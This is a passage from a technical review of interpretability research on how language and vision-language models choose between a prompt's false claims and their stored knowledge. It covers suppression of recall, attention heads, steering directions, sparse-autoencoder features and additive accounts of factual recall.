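This is prevention, because the false statement changes recall at the subject before the answer reaches the last position. The MLPs are probably writing less "France" rather than more "Tokyo", though M alone can't distinguish the two because it compares the answers. If they were writing more "Tokyo", removing them after a name should have moved the preference clearly towards "France", but it had comparatively little effect.

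**Feeding later vectors into the first layer.** This method, called back-patching, gives a model more layers in which to use information it computes late. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for questions that require two facts in sequence, where the model may find the first fact only after the layers that hold the second. Paraselli and colleagues took the picture's vectors from a layer in the second half of the model, in a run without the false statement, and inserted them at the first layer. The share of stored answers fell to near the level for names. Vectors from near the middle were enough in Gemma, while Ministral needed later ones.

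They conclude that the model takes many layers to work out what a picture shows. By the time it can connect the picture to the false statement, the MLPs have already added the stored fact.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) report a seemingly conflicting result in *Too Late to Recall*. They trained simple classifiers to identify the object in an image from a model's internal vectors. In three LLaVA models, the classifiers did poorly until the middle or late layers, but they did well from the start in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two of the three models in which Paraselli and colleagues report slow recognition. The findings could both be right, because the classifiers only had to distinguish 50 object classes, which is easier than recognising a particular person or painting.

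The explanation is also puzzling, because early MLPs can supply facts about the Eiffel Tower only if the picture's vectors already identify it in some form. The delay may therefore come less from recognizing the entity than from getting its vectors into a form that matches the written name. Another test by Paraselli and colleagues supports this. They replaced the name in the false statement with a picture ("The entity pictured is located in Tokyo"). The models gave fewer stored answers when the question used the same picture and more when it used a name. A different picture of the same entity had a weaker effect than the identical one.

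Gemma-3-27B, which showed almost no difference between names and pictures, suppressed recall after both. Size alone can't explain this, because larger Qwen and Ministral models still showed a gap. The mechanism also doesn't cover celebrities' birth years. Removing the MLPs didn't shift the preference towards the prompt's answer after either a name or a picture, so there was no sign of recall for the context to suppress.

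It is unknown whether prevention also explains how current assistants behave. Most of the assistants Jeripity Venkata tested repeated a lone false sentence nearly every time, but their answers can't show at which stage the sentence prevailed over the stored fact.

### Pictures that contradict what the model knows

An image can also contradict what the model has stored. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) extended their Redefine experiment to images of implausible scenes. One shows a wolf howling at the sun, with the text "The wolf is howling at the". From the text alone, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gives "moon" a probability of 78%. With the image, "moon" falls to 17% and "sun" reaches 26%. The model preferred the common-sense word to the one from the image in only 27% of 436 such examples.

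Logit attribution at the last position showed that attention mostly favoured the image and MLPs often favoured common sense, most strongly in the upper layers. Ortu and colleagues selected the 20 heads that most favoured each side. The heads that favoured the image gave it 61% of their attention, while those that favoured common sense gave it 29%. When the researchers reduced the image heads' attention to the image and increased the common-sense heads' attention to the text, the share of common-sense answers rose from 27% to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT and from about 20% to 83% in Gemma3-12B. Doing the same to 100 random heads made little difference.

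This is evidence of outvoting. The common-sense word could still win when the intervention changed only what certain heads passed to the last position, so the image hadn't erased that word. As in the Redefine experiment, though, some of the gain may come from lowering "sun" rather than raising "moon".

Visual evidence seems to have an advantage over stored knowledge. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) gave five models of 3 to 10 billion parameters pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. The models gave the usual colour only 18% to 56% of the time. When they did, removing 2.5% to 4.8% of the attention heads changed 68% to 96% of those answers. Removing the same heads changed at most 7.5% of answers when the question was about the colour in the picture.

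Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models give the visible colour by default and need a small set of heads to give the stored colour. But they found these heads by comparing the two questions, so some of the heads may respond to the word "usually" instead of retrieving the colour. When they selected heads by changing the picture instead, removing those heads changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of the answers about the visible colour, so the default also depends on particular heads in some models. They made all these interventions at the last position, so the results can't show whether the blue picture also weakened recall at the word "strawberry".

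## One direction in the model's activity that sets which source it follows

Yu and colleagues steered a model by scaling single heads, and Li and colleagues by correcting groups of heads in a second run. A model might also select a source before it retrieves either answer. A middle layer could write a value that means "follow the passage" or "follow memory", and later layers could read this value and retrieve the matching answer. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for such a shared signal in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. In models from three families, they found a single direction in the residual stream that switches many answers from one source to the other.

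### A task with two right answers

Each prompt in the task contains a passage that contradicts a known fact, a question about the fact, and an instruction to follow or ignore the passage. If the passage claims that the capital of France is London, the right answer is "London" after "Only listen to the context" and "Paris" after "Ignore the context". The two prompts differ only in the instruction, so any difference inside the model comes from it. Most of the passages are fluent paragraphs, which makes these coherent conflicts. One passage describes how Pasi Rautiainen, who is Finnish, loves Tunisia and became an honorary citizen there, and the question asks which country he is a citizen of.

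Minder and colleagues counted a passage as solved only if the model answered correctly under both instructions, so a model that always follows the passage scores zero. After training on 2,048 examples of the task, the instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B scored 85% to 95%. Without this training, Llama scored about 88% when the prompt began with ten worked examples. The trained Llama did slightly worse on questions that needed an extra step of reasoning, and much worse on sums where the passage redefined a number ("5 = 9").

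### Where the instruction takes effect

To find the layers involved, the researchers ran the trained Llama with one instruction and stored the attention blocks' outputs at the last position. They then inserted these outputs into a run with the other instruction. Replacing the attention outputs in layers 12 to 16, out of 32, was enough to switch the answer in both directions.

To test whether layers 12 to 16 carry the answer itself or only the instruction, Minder and colleagues used the model to translate its own intermediate vectors into words. When the replacement switched the answer to "London", that word stayed improbable until after layer 24. So these layers seem to carry the instruction, and a later layer seems to add the answer. Layer 24 looks like a good candidate, because the researchers could not swap either kind of answer without it.

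The order is less clear for the remembered answer, because attention in layers 13 to 18 brings in much of it, and those layers overlap with the ones that carry the instruction. Other sets of layers also worked in some tests, so the set the search found is sufficient but not unique.

### Setting one value

The vector h at the last position of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. For any direction u of length 1, the dot product u · h gives the vector's value along that direction, and one can replace this value with a chosen number c while leaving everything else in h alone:

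h′ = h − (u · h)u + c·u

To find u, Minder and colleagues took pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction and copied the value along u after layer 16 from the first run into the second. They adjusted u until this made the model give the first run's answer as reliably as possible. Then they deleted the instruction from the prompts and set the value by hand, using +6 to make the model answer from the passage and −6 to make it answer from memory.

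With the value set this way, the trained Llama gave both right answers for 83% of passages, compared with 95% when it had written instructions. The same direction also worked in models that had not been trained on the task. The ordinary instruct model reached 73%, far more than with written instructions. The base model scored 0% by itself, but with ten worked examples in the prompt it did better than the steered trained model. The direction worked relatively poorly in a base model that the researchers had trained separately on the task, perhaps because its weights had moved furthest from those of the model where they found the direction.

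Gemma and Mistral each needed their own direction and values, but the results were similar. Steering towards the passage worked best when the passage stated the answer outright, so the direction may control copying from a passage more than reasoning from it.

### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a very large set. Because only a few features are active at once, each tends to correspond to one recognisable property of the text. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) used such features in a method called SpARE, described in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*.

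They gave no instruction about which source to use. The models answered questions about passages with a substituted answer, and the researchers sorted the prompts by the source each model had followed. For every feature they computed its mutual information with this choice, which measures how much the feature's activity reveals about the source. They kept the features that revealed the most and split them into those more active before answers from memory and those more active before answers from the passage. To steer towards memory, SpARE adds the first kind and removes the second:

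h′ = h + α(features added − features removed)

Before multiplying by α, the edit never removes more of a feature than is present or adds more than the usual amount. It covers four middle layers in the Llama models and six later ones in Gemma, where it changes less than 0.05% of the features.

The table gives the share of exact matches on NQ-Swap, a dataset by Longpre and colleagues.

| Model | Memory's answer, unaltered | Memory's answer, steered to memory | Passage's answer, unaltered | Passage's answer, steered to passage |
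| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.6% | 47.5% | 42.7% | 77.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.2% | 43.8% | 41.7% | 69.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26.3% | 44.1% | 46.0% | 73.8% |

As in the experiments on single heads, steering towards memory was harder than steering towards the passage. SpARE beat the other steering methods tested, but worked examples in the prompt came close on this dataset. For Llama-3-8B, the worked examples gave 43.7% towards memory and 73.4% towards the passage.

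### Later tests

In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026), Lou, Hu and colleagues ran both methods on four instruct models in October 2026. Only Qwen3-8B is of a newer generation than the models in the original studies. They also tested a simpler direction of their own, the average difference between the model's state after a question alone and after the same question with a contradicting passage.

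In each cell below, the first figure is the share of NQ-Swap replies with only the stored answer after steering towards memory. The second is the share with only the passage's answer after steering towards the passage.

| Model | Unaltered | Direction found by swapping values | SpARE | Average difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% / 49.4% | 53.5% / 52.3% | 58.7% / 52.7% | 56.8% / 55.5% |
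| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% / 36.7% | 50.8% / 46.1% | 49.2% / 54.4% | 54.6% / 56.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% / 52.6% | 58.6% / 60.7% | 77.3% / 68.3% | 80.9% / 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2% / 45.8% | 52.1% / 54.6% | 55.4% / 55.9% | 59.0% / 60.2% |

Both older methods moved every model in the intended direction, but often not by much. Minder and colleagues' method shifted answers towards memory by 25.8 points in Gemma but only 4.3 in Qwen3. These figures somewhat understate the effect, since replies that name both answers count for neither. Even so, the methods seem to influence the choice strongly without fully controlling it. Steering was also uneven in code generation, where *That's Deprecated!* (2025) found that success depended on the task and on which source the researchers steered towards.

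SpARE also seems to use far more features than it needs. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, reran it on questions where the models had ignored the passage. On NQ-Swap it switched 69–70% of answers in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and 49% in Llama-3.1-8B. But in two late layers of Gemma, some single features worked better than the full set SpARE had selected, and most of the others had little effect. Steering one feature made others more active in later layers. When Zhang and colleagues used these links to choose eight features in Gemma, and steered them more strongly, they got better results than SpARE.

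Another objection is that one direction is too few. A single value can represent more reliance on the passage only as less reliance on memory, but both may contribute to the answer when the passage supports a stored fact. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, studied the same three model families and found that one direction could not separate the two contributions across such cases. They fitted two perpendicular directions, one for each source. As the model reached its final answer, its state lined up more with the passage's direction when the sources conflicted and more with memory's direction when they agreed. Their score compares only how strongly the state lines up with each direction, so it doesn't by itself measure how much each source contributed.

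### The case for a selection signal

Minder and colleagues conclude that the direction is fundamental to how these models choose a source. Their best evidence is that it works in models that weren't trained on the task, which means the later layers already respond to it. When the prompts did contain instructions, the two instructions pushed the value along the direction further apart in versions of Llama that were better at the task (a correlation of 0.908). They found u by swapping values that the model itself had produced, so the switch doesn't depend on pushing the model into states it never reaches.

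SpARE adds evidence from prompts without instructions, where the features differ according to the source the model followed. Zhao and colleagues also noticed that when a model answers from the passage, the residual stream is more skewed from about layer 19, with a few entries much larger than the rest. Steering Llama-3-8B towards the passage at layer 15 produced the same pattern in the later layers. The steered model's state therefore resembles that of a model that follows the passage without steering, although the pattern may result from being about to copy a word, whether or not the model was steered.

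Some evidence suggests that the signal is also shared between tasks. Lou and colleagues applied the direction they had found on NQ-Swap to ParaConflict, the collection by Li and colleagues, and the share of answers Llama gave from stored facts rose from 15.8% to 83.9%. Steering the other way improved the use of retrieved documents and long conversations, and slightly improved how well formatting rules were followed. The direction barely transferred to CounterFact, where the share of stored answers rose only from 35.7% to 38.9%.

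### The case that steering pushes many components at once

In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the residual stream after layer 16 changes the input to about 480 attention heads at the last position. If 100 of them each shifted the difference between the two answers' logits by 0.03 (an invented figure), the total shift of 3 would multiply the odds between the answers by about 20. This could happen even if none of these heads used the direction to select a source. Minder and colleagues chose u for its power to change the answer, so their search would have found such a direction whether or not it works like a selection signal.

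A control by Lou and colleagues supports this reading. They built a second direction from irrelevant passages, which offer no rival answer. On ParaConflict, steering towards memory raised stored answers from 15.9% to 86.5% with the direction from contradicting passages, and to 74.0% with the one from irrelevant passages. On three other datasets, the direction from irrelevant passages gave 48% to 71% of the full gain. Much of the steering effect therefore seems to come from making the model's state resemble the one it has when the prompt contains no passage. When steering towards the passage on ParaConflict, the control direction raised answers that matched the passage only from 81.7% to 83.2%, while the original direction raised them to 96.5%. The original direction therefore encodes more than whether some text came before the question.

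Steering also has effects that it shouldn't have if it only changed which source the model follows. When the prompt contained no contradicting passage, steering towards memory lowered accuracy to between 80.8% and 98.0%, depending on the dataset, on questions the models had all answered correctly without steering. The effect was more extreme with SpARE when Zhao and colleagues removed the features of the unwanted source without adding any others. The models then never gave either source's answer. If those features only selected a source, the models should still have been able to give the other answer. The multiplier α may partly explain this, because the main experiments set it to about 2 or 3, which subtracts a feature two or three times over.

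### Swapping the model's own values

Successful steering doesn't show which of these two accounts is right. A better test is to run the model on prompts where it chooses different sources, then swap only the values it produces along the direction. Minder and colleagues did this for prompts with explicit instructions, so their results are good evidence that the direction carries an instruction about which source to use. The iPhone prompt contains no such instruction, and the model might resolve that conflict without using the direction much.

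Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, studied something closer to the case where the prompt doesn't tell the model which source to follow. They kept a false claim fixed and varied how much authority the prompt gave it, from "The grass is definitely purple" to an unverified rumour that the grass is purple. Qwen2.5-7B followed the claim in 90% of the high-authority prompts and 14% of the low-authority ones. They used only prompts with true claims to find the direction that separates high from low authority, so the direction could not simply encode whether a claim conflicts with the model's stored facts.

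Steering the model by adding this direction to the rumour prompts raised the share that followed the claim from 14% to 76%, but this took four times the average difference between the two kinds of prompt. Shih and colleagues then swapped the natural values along the direction between matched prompts, at eight layers in turn. This shrank the gap between high and low authority by 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B. Swapping along random directions hardly changed the gap.

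If the direction carried the whole effect of authority, exchanging the values would have reversed the gap, a change of 200%. Each swap instead moved the choice by about 34%, 28% and 15% of the gap on average. The models do use the direction, but most of the effect of authority does not pass through it.

Adding a second direction raised the average effect in Qwen from 33% of the gap to 69%. But second directions fitted with shuffled labels did at least as well in all 99 attempts, so this gain is little evidence about authority. It is consistent with the account that many different changes to the residual stream can switch the model's answer.

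The directions also differed between tasks. On questions about what objects are made of, the direction found on the colour questions closed 8.5% of the gap, while one found on the material questions closed 57.4%. In a third test, with facts about states and countries, a direction found on one set of facts separated high from low authority almost perfectly in the other set. But exchanging values along that direction at any single layer shifted the model's choice by at most 3.8 percentage points, while the wording of the claim shifted it by 45 to 49. Exchanging values at several layers might have had a larger effect.

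This result is compatible with the successful transfer that Lou and colleagues report, because the two experiments measure different things. Lou and colleagues chose how far to shift the model's activity along the direction, while Shih and colleagues used only the variation that the model produces by itself. Shifting activity along a direction can change answers on a new task even if the model's own activity on that task hardly varies along it in a way that affects the choice. The evidence that a shared direction can control the choice is therefore stronger than the evidence that models normally use it. For prompts without instructions, the natural swaps support several partial, task-dependent signals better than one general signal.

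## What "competition" could mean and how each meaning would show

Ortu and colleagues use "competition of mechanisms" for the way recall or copying comes to dominate the prediction. This usage leaves open whether the two processes affect each other. The two answers may share only a probability distribution, or the two sources may share one head's attention. Alternatively, one process may weaken the other, or a common signal may select which of them acts. All four possibilities can produce the same final probabilities, but they should lead to different results when an experimenter removes one process and measures what the other still contributes.

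### Sharing one probability distribution

Probabilities add up to one, so raising Google's logit lowers Apple's probability even if the components that write "Google" have no contact with those that write "Apple". Some illustrative numbers show how misleading this can be. Suppose copying adds 6 to Google's logit, recall adds 4 to Apple's, and a suppressing head takes 1 from Google's. The logits are then 5 and 4. Counting only these two tokens, Google's probability is

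e^5 / (e^5 + e^4) = 73%.

If an experimenter multiplies the suppressing head's output by five, Google's logit falls to 6 − 5 = 1 and Apple's probability rises to 95%. Recall still contributes 4, although someone who only counted answers might conclude that the model now recalls more.

Recall does matter to the outcome, as the next table shows. It adds a third token, "the", with a logit of 2.

| Change | Logit of Google | Logit of Apple | Most probable token |
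| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 4 | Google (71%) |
| Suppressor × 5 | 1 | 4 | Apple (84%) |
| Suppressor × 5, recall removed | 1 | 0 | the (67%) |
| Recall removed | 5 | 0 | Google (95%) |
| Copying removed | −1 | 4 | Apple (88%) |

When the suppressor is boosted and recall is removed, the model writes neither name. Recall therefore determines which word the boost makes more likely, although the boost doesn't strengthen recall.

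If the two processes only share a distribution, removing copying should leave Apple's logit unchanged and raise the probability of every token except Google by the same factor. In the table, Apple is e^2 (about 7.4) times as probable as "the" with or without copying. If that ratio rose when copying was removed, the removal must have changed something besides Google's logit.

This test is more complicated in real models, because removing a component also changes how the final normalisation scales every logit. McGrath and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the scale at its value from the intact run. They also subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary, to remove shifts that affect all tokens equally.

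### Sharing one head's attention

A head's attention weights also add up to one. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on "Google", 0.2 on "iPhone" and 0.2 on the other words. If an experimenter blocks "Google" before the softmax, the other weights grow in proportion, and the weight on "iPhone" rises to 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The head now extracts 2.5 times as much from "iPhone", so Apple's logit should rise. If the experimenter instead sets the weight on "Google" to zero after the softmax, the weight on "iPhone" stays at 0.2. The difference between these two runs measures how much the positions were competing for attention.

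Ortu and colleagues changed attention weights after the softmax, so they couldn't have detected this kind of competition. Li and colleagues' two-layer model has it by design, because one head serves both tasks. In a large model, the effect may be small even where one head reads both words. For example, if a head gives 0.6 of its attention to "Google", 0.01 to "iPhone" and 0.39 to the first token of the prompt, blocking "Google" before the softmax would raise the weight on "iPhone" to only 0.025.

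Some behaviour looks like competition for attention. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted true statements about other countries' capitals between the false statement and the question. The more they inserted, the less often Pythia models of nearly every size repeated the false capital. Such a prompt has many cities in positions an induction head would attend to, so the false one should get less attention. But a list of true capitals may also make a model more likely to continue with true ones. A Wikipedia description of the country, with the capital removed, had a similar effect. Only a measurement inside the model could distinguish these explanations.

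### One process weakening the other

If copying inhibits recall, removing copying should make the recall components themselves write more "Apple". The suppressing head in the worked example doesn't inhibit copying in this sense. It cancels part of what the copying heads have written, but they still write 6.

McGrath and colleagues define two effects that make this measurable. The direct effect of removing a component is the change in the output when every other component keeps its value from the intact run. The total effect is the change when later components can respond. For Apple's logit,

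response of the other components = total effect − direct effect.

Suppose recall adds 2 to the logit for Apple while copying is active and 4 after copying is removed, and copying adds nothing to that logit itself. Removing copying then has a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of +2, so the whole change is recall's response to the removal. If the two processes interacted only by sharing a probability distribution, that response would be 0.

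A removal that doesn't change the output is harder to interpret. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model whose output is x + f. In one version, f always equals −x and cancels x. In the other, f is zero while x is present and takes x's former value when x is removed. Removing x leaves the output unchanged in both versions, so the experimenter has to compare the other components' contributions before and after the removal.

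Finding out whether inhibition runs in one direction or both requires removing each process in turn. Within one prediction, information moves only from lower to higher layers and from earlier to later positions, so two single components can't inhibit each other. Mutual inhibition would need groups of components spread over several layers. For example, in a Redefine prompt, the false statement can weaken recall at the second "iPhone", but recall there can't change the vector at "Google", which comes earlier. Recall could only affect how later components use that vector.

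Paraselli and colleagues found that attention to the false statement reduces what later MLPs add at a named entity, which is inhibition in the direction this order allows. Their interventions at the entity's tokens don't test whether recall also weakens copying.

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured a related conflict over the meanings of words. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The definition calls for "forest", while the usual meaning suggests "hospital". A control prompt replaces "doctor" with a neutral word such as "class". Compared with the neutral word, the familiar word reduced the defined answer's lead in all 11 models, by an average of 1.3 to 2.7 units of log-probability.

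If the usual association simply added to the score, each extra unit of preference for "hospital" in a prompt without the definition should reduce the lead of "forest" by about one unit. In Wang's regression, the lead fell by only about 0.1 units overall, and by 0.2 for arbitrary definitions like this one. The definition therefore seems to weaken the old association as well as outweigh it. The evidence is indirect, though, because some of the preference may come from the answer words themselves, and that part would also be present in the control prompt and cancel out.

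Wang also restored nearly all of the defined answer's lead over the familiar answer in five models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, using definitions such as "small means big", where "tiny" is the familiar answer. This was done by copying internal vectors from the control prompt at three positions (the defined word, its definition and the word in the question). In Gemma-2-2B, the defined answer's logit rose by 0.17 and the familiar answer's fell by 3.72. When the vector at the definition came from a different item, the familiar answer's logit fell further, by 6.02, but the defined answer's fell by 8.04, so the defined answer's lead shrank.

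Measuring only the familiar answer would have made both interventions look successful. Part of the two drops may also be a shift shared by the whole vocabulary, which the average-logit correction would remove.

### A common signal that selects a process

If a signal switches copying on and recall off, removing copying doesn't bring recall back, so the model should give neither answer, or give "Apple" only if recall was still partly active. Changing the signal should strengthen one process and weaken the other at the same time.

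Distinguishing selection from the other possibilities also requires knowing what recall contributes when the prompt contains no false statement. The table gives invented values for recall's contribution to Apple's logit.

| Relation between the processes | No false statement | False statement | False statement, copying removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared probabilities only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shared attention | 4 | 2 | 4 if blocked before the softmax, 2 if after |
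| Copying inhibits recall | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A signal selects copying | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The result depends on what the experimenter removes. The inhibition that Paraselli and colleagues found acts earlier, at the entity's tokens, so removing only the heads that write "Google" at the last position would leave it intact, and the result would look like selection.

The direction that Minder and colleagues found makes a selection signal plausible. Shih and colleagues tested whether such a signal means the same thing in different tasks. They took the values that represent high or low authority in questions about colours and inserted them into questions about materials, along directions found for materials. This closed 68% of the gap between high-authority and low-authority prompts. When they scrambled which values stood for high and low authority, the insertion closed only 8%. Average values worked about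 as well as values from individual prompts, so the inserted values seem to carry little information beyond whether authority is high or low.

Such a signal can also lose most of its influence while the model still represents it. Shih and colleagues added redundant sentences, such as statements that each entity is itself, to their questions about states and countries. The effect of authority on the model's choice shrank by 74% to 87%, but about nine-tenths of the internal representation of authority remained.

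Instructions don't always make a model rely only on the intended source either. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier work by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that call for stored knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a highly plausible contradiction. Jeripity Venkata's three situations classify prompts by form, and a model could handle each form through any of the processes in the table.

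### The additive account of factual recall

Recall may itself be a sum of separate processes. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They call a computation additive if it meets three conditions:

1. Several components independently and directly raise the right answer's logit, relative to the average over the vocabulary.
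2. These components differ in which other tokens they raise.
3. Their contributions add up on the right answer, even if no single component ranks it first.

The paper gives the example of a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 to "true" if it is divisible by 3, and a constant adds 1.5 to "false". (The paper gives the constant as −1.5 for "false", but the sign must be reversed for the example to work.) The number 12 gets 2 points for "true", which exceeds 1.5, so the model answers "true". The number 4 gets only 1, so the model answers "false". Neither circuit can solve the task alone, and neither uses the other's result.

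Chughtai and colleagues found four kinds of contribution to recall in prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads attend to "country of" and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject. Mixed heads attend to both, and MLPs at the last position also raise the scores of many countries. "Italy" gets the highest score because both the subject and the relation support it. Subject heads also raise words that don't fit the question. For example, one raises "basketball" even when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from.

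The four kinds supplied 18%, 24%, 27% and 30% of the right answer's logit, respectively, after Chughtai and colleagues left out several components that suppress it. Cutting the direct path from any one kind to the output increased the model's loss by 11% to 714% across all eight relations they report.

Two positions can also share a mixed head's attention while favouring the same answer. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", head L22H15 adds about 0.40 to "basketball" from the subject and 1.03 from the relation.

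The evidence that contributions are separate is stronger than the evidence that they are independent. Chughtai and colleagues cut only direct paths to avoid self-repair, but this also kept other components from responding. Their test therefore shows that each contribution matters, but not whether it would stay the same without the others. They also found a dependence in Pythia-6.9B, where head L26H6 raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while reading only the relation. When they blocked attention from the relation's words to the subject, the head no longer favoured the right sport.

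Chughtai and colleagues don't study contradicting prompts, but suggest them for future work. If their additive account extends to the iPhone prompt, subject heads would raise the score of "Apple", relation heads would raise the scores of many companies, including both "Apple" and "Google", and copying heads would raise the score of "Google". The relation heads, which they describe as part of recall, would then help the false answer as much as the true one. Removing these heads could let a word like "the" become the top prediction without changing the difference between the scores of "Apple" and "Google".

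On this view, "competition" might describe only the final softmax. A supporter of the additive account could say that recall and copying each make their usual contribution, and the model favors the answer with the larger total. The head that raises "basketball" for a question about countries fits this account well, since the right country can still score highest without anything switching that head off.

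Supporters of the term "competition of mechanisms" could reply that it doesn't require the processes to interact. The term is about which process dominates the answer and where in the model this happens, and when contributions favour different answers, their sum still favours one of them. They could add that the additive account leaves out part of what they study. A head that only lowers "Google" contributes almost nothing to Apple's logit relative to the average, so it fails the first of the three conditions. Heads like L10H7 also respond to the output of earlier heads, so they don't act independently.

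Every output in the residual stream is a term in the sum, whatever caused it, so both the additive account and its rival can treat the suppressing head's output as one more term. They differ only in whether they predict that one term changes when another is removed, which the removal tests measure.

### Questions that need both sources

All four meanings require recall and copying to favour different answers, but some questions can only be answered using both the prompt and stored knowledge. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that even context that complements what a model knows can keep it from using that knowledge fully.

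Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, studied a harder case, in which a premise contradicts one stored fact and the answer depends on another. For example, if Paris were in Spain, people there would speak Spanish. The model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still recall which language people speak in Spain. The table shows the three kinds of question they distinguish, with the answers that copying alone or recall alone would give.

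| Premise and question | Right answer | Copying alone | Recall alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in Spain. What language do people speak there? | Spanish | Spain | French |
| Paris is in Italy. Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy | Italy | France |
| New York is in Canada. Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | France | Canada | France |

Copying alone and recall alone each get one of the three right. "Spanish" needs both, so removing either should make the model get it wrong. A signal that selected one source for the whole prompt couldn't produce "Spanish" either, because each step needs a different source.

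Yamin and colleagues first gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, where guessing scores 50%. When a question's premise agreed with stored knowledge, accuracy was 90% to 100%. When the premise added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy eat vegetables, accuracy fell to 60% to 75%. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its accuracy on these questions to about 90%. When the premise contradicted stored knowledge, accuracy was close to 50% and fine-tuning helped only slightly.

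A score near 50% could mean that a model ignored the premise, followed it without recalling the next fact, or guessed. Yamin and colleagues report that answers alternated between the stored and the stated facts. Some questions were also debatable. In one, the premise is that excessive rain expands deserts, and the question is whether such rain promotes cactus growth. A model could accept the premise and still reasonably doubt that it does.

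The researchers then trained small transformers from scratch on an invented network of facts, which the models learned to combine in two steps. Fine-tuning on questions with contradicting premises taught the models shortcuts. They first learned to repeat the name in the premise, which solves questions like the one about Italy, but got worse at those questions with more training. They never did well on questions with an irrelevant premise, although a third of the examples had one. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the models to write out both steps of ordinary factual questions, accuracy reached 100%, so fine-tuning itself was not the problem.

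These small models relied too much on the prompt, whereas Yamin and colleagues say the large ones often relied only on stored facts. They suggest that training for factual accuracy explains the difference. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Jeripity Venkata's tests, in which assistants readily accepted a false sentence.

The small models did learn to combine the two sources when their training included questions with contradicting premises from the start. Accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest of the three kinds of question, and the models learned faster when a special token marked the questions with contradicting premises. A transformer can therefore learn when to override one stored fact and keep using another, even though fine-tuning failed to teach this.
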